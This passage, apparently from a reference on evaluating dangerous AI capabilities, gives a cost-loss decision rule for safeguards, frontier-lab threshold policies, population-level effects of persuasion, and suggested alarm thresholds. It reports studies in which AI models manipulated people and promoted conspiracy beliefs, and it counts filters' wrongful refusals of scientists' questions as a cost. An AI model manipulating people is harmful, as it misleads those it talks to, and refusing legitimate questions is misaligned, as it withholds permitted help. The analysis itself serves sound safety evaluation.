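The benchmark is also less useful where expertise is common, as it is in persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed members of the public by more than twice as much as elite debaters did. But skilled persuaders have always been common, so an AI that matches them doesn't remove a barrier that had kept society safe. The danger from persuasive AI comes from how many people it can talk to at once and how cheaply.

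### When to act

Once an evaluator has chosen a dangerous size, three quantities determine whether to act. Write p for the probability that the true effect exceeds the dangerous size, C for the cost of acting, and L for the loss that acting would avoid if the effect is that large. Acting costs C whether or not the model is dangerous. Doing nothing risks losing L with probability p, an average loss of p × L. It is therefore better to act when

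p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose stronger filters on a model cost $20 million, including the inconvenience to scientists whose legitimate questions they block. If the filters would prevent a $400 million loss, the company should install them when p is above 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. If they would prevent a $4 billion loss, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Because a missed danger now costs ten times as much and a false alarm costs the same, it makes sense to accept about ten times as many false alarms for each danger caught.

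If the dangerous size in a laboratory trial is a risk ratio of 3.3, or 15 points, the mixture prior from the previous section gives a probability of about 9% that a new model exceeds it. A trial as precise as the invented one in that section would lower the probability to about 1% if it found a ratio of 1.5 and raise it to about 28% if it found a ratio of 4. The table shows what the rule recommends when acting costs $20 million.

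| Loss avoided | Act if p is above | Before the trial (p = 9%) | Trial finds 1.5 (p = 1%) | Trial finds 4 (p = 28%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| $100 million | 20% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| $400 million | 5% | Act | Wait | Act |
| $4 billion | 0.5% | Act | Act | Act |

If the loss avoided is $400 million, the company should install the filters before the trial and could remove them after a reassuring result. If it is $4 billion, the company should use the filters whichever of the two results it gets, so neither would change its decision.

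Under the rule, a result can also warrant action without being statistically significant. With $400 million at stake, any estimated ratio above about 2.2 puts p above 5%. The 95% interval for an estimate of 2.2 would run from about 0.8 to 5.9, which includes a ratio of 1, or no effect.

The "cannot rule out" standard is a special case of this rule. If the evaluator starts with no view about the effect, the true effect has a 2.5% chance of lying above the upper end of a 95% interval. Acting whenever the interval reaches the dangerous size therefore makes sense if acting would prevent a loss about 40 times as large as the one it causes. A company that uses the standard implicitly makes a similar judgement about the stakes.

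The rule depends on the prior and on the estimated loss, L. With the narrow prior from the previous section, a trial result of 4 gives a p of about 2% instead of 28%, which would reverse the decision in two rows of the table. Estimates of the loss are even less reliable than the prior, and a tenfold error in L shifts the threshold tenfold. The rule also treats every effect above the dangerous size as equally harmful. A fuller calculation would multiply the loss at each possible effect size by the probability of that size and add up the results, which would give more weight to a small chance of a very large effect.

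L is only the part of the loss that acting would prevent, so a filter that attackers can easily get around makes L small. Under its framework, Google also considers whether another company's public model offers the same help with weaker safeguards, in which case restricting its own model may achieve little. This reasoning is sound for one company's decision, but if every company follows it, each can use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own.

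### False alarms and graded responses

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give warning before a model reaches one. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

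Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions but stayed below the alert threshold. Google had revised its framework in the meantime, so staying below the threshold doesn't show that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway.

A false alarm does less damage when the first response is cheap. An evaluator can apply the rule to each possible response in turn by comparing its extra cost with the extra loss it would avoid. In this invented example, a dangerous model would cause a $400 million loss if the company did nothing.

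| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Act if p is above | Same, if the losses are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts more closely | $2 million | $100 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| Add stronger filters | $20 million | $200 million | 10% | 1% |
| Delay the release | $80 million | $100 million | 80% | 8% |

If p is 9%, the company should monitor accounts but not yet add filters. If a trial then raises p to 28%, the company should add the filters too. If the losses were ten times as large, a p of 9% would justify all three responses.

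The companies' policies have some steps of this kind. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards during development for one that reaches Critical. Google added its lower, tracked levels in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

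Righetti points out that recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts work only when a trial finds danger will have to delay its release or go without the filters. The probability that justifies starting to build a safeguard should therefore be lower than the one that justifies switching it on. Using a safeguard early also gives developers time to reduce wrongful refusals, which lowers C for later decisions.

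### From one conversation to a whole population

In persuasion, the effect on each person may be harmless while the total effect is not. Suppose an AI chat moves opinions by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts a month, and a campaign reaches 5% of the population:

average change in the population = 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points

Whether 0.2 points matters depends on the decision at stake. Suppose ratings of a referendum proposal follow a bell curve centred on 50, with the 22-point spread of the British trial, and people vote for whichever side they rate higher. About 1.8% of people then fall in each one-point band near the middle. A lasting change of 4 points switches the votes of about 7% of the people reached, or 0.36% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 0.7 percentage points, which could decide a very close referendum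 but few others.

The real figure is probably smaller, since effects seem weaker outside paid surveys and the other side can use AI too. It would be larger if a campaign could concentrate on one small area. Reaching half the voters in a single district would change the average opinion there by 2 points and the margin by about 7.

The average effect matters little when the danger comes from a few people. If a campaign reaches 2.5 million people and leads one in 10,000 of them to support violence, it creates 250 people who support violence while barely changing average opinion. No ordinary persuasion trial would detect this. Researchers also cannot ethically cause participants serious harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues used tasks with small stakes for this reason, and because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

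Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for persuasion. Its exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation describes a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against this level. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert threshold.

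The result was unsurprising compared with those of earlier models, but those models may already have been dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model had a large effect on investment preferences, but Google's framework gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much larger the effect would have to be to reach it. King (2026), writing for Google in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

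The effects of persuasion can be easier to undo than those of an attack. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

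Both findings affect the threshold for acting. It should be higher if corrections work, because they reduce the loss from a persuasive model, and lower if a simple instruction removes most of the effect, because acting then takes little effort. But corrections help only if they reach the people whom the AI misled, and anyone running an open model can delete the instruction.

### Suggested alarm thresholds

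The sizes below are judgements made for this reference, and nobody has tested them. "Expected" is the median of the suggested prior for each type of trial. An estimate is "notable" if it is surprising or close to the alarming size, which makes the trial worth repeating. "Alarming" refers to the true effect and is the dangerous size to use in the decision rule, so an evaluator may have good reason to act even when a trial's estimate is below it.

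The thresholds for laboratory work are meant for trials whose control group succeeds about as rarely as Active Site's did. Reaching the figure for AI research should only prompt further checks, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, as Anthropic states in its policy.

| Type of trial | Expected | Notable | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift: novices, written or computer-based biology | Risk ratio 2.5 | Risk ratio 5 | Novices with AI match experts who have the same time and no AI; confirm in a laboratory |
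| Uplift: novices, complete laboratory project | Risk ratio 1.5 | Risk ratio 2 | 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the gap between novices and experts |
| Uplift: biologists with doctorates, written protocols | 1.7 times the control group's average score | 2 times | Several protocols with no critical failure, where the control group has none |
| Persuasion: policy opinions, straight after a chat | 10 points | 18 points | No fixed size; measure again after a month |
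| Persuasion: policy opinions, a month later | 4 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| Persuasion: well-known candidates, polarized country | 3 points | 8 points | 5 points that last a month |
| Persuasion: signing a petition or giving money | 5 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 5 percentage points on an action that seriously harms the person or others |
| Persuasion: everyday exposure over several weeks | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
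| Assistance: time on short, set tasks | 45% less | 75% less | None, unless the task itself is dangerous |
| Assistance: time on experts' own large projects | 20% less | 40% less | 50% less on AI research; check the pace of progress directly |
| Assistance: learning, tested without AI | 0 SD | A loss of 0.1 SD or a gain of 0.4 SD | A loss of 0.2 SD |
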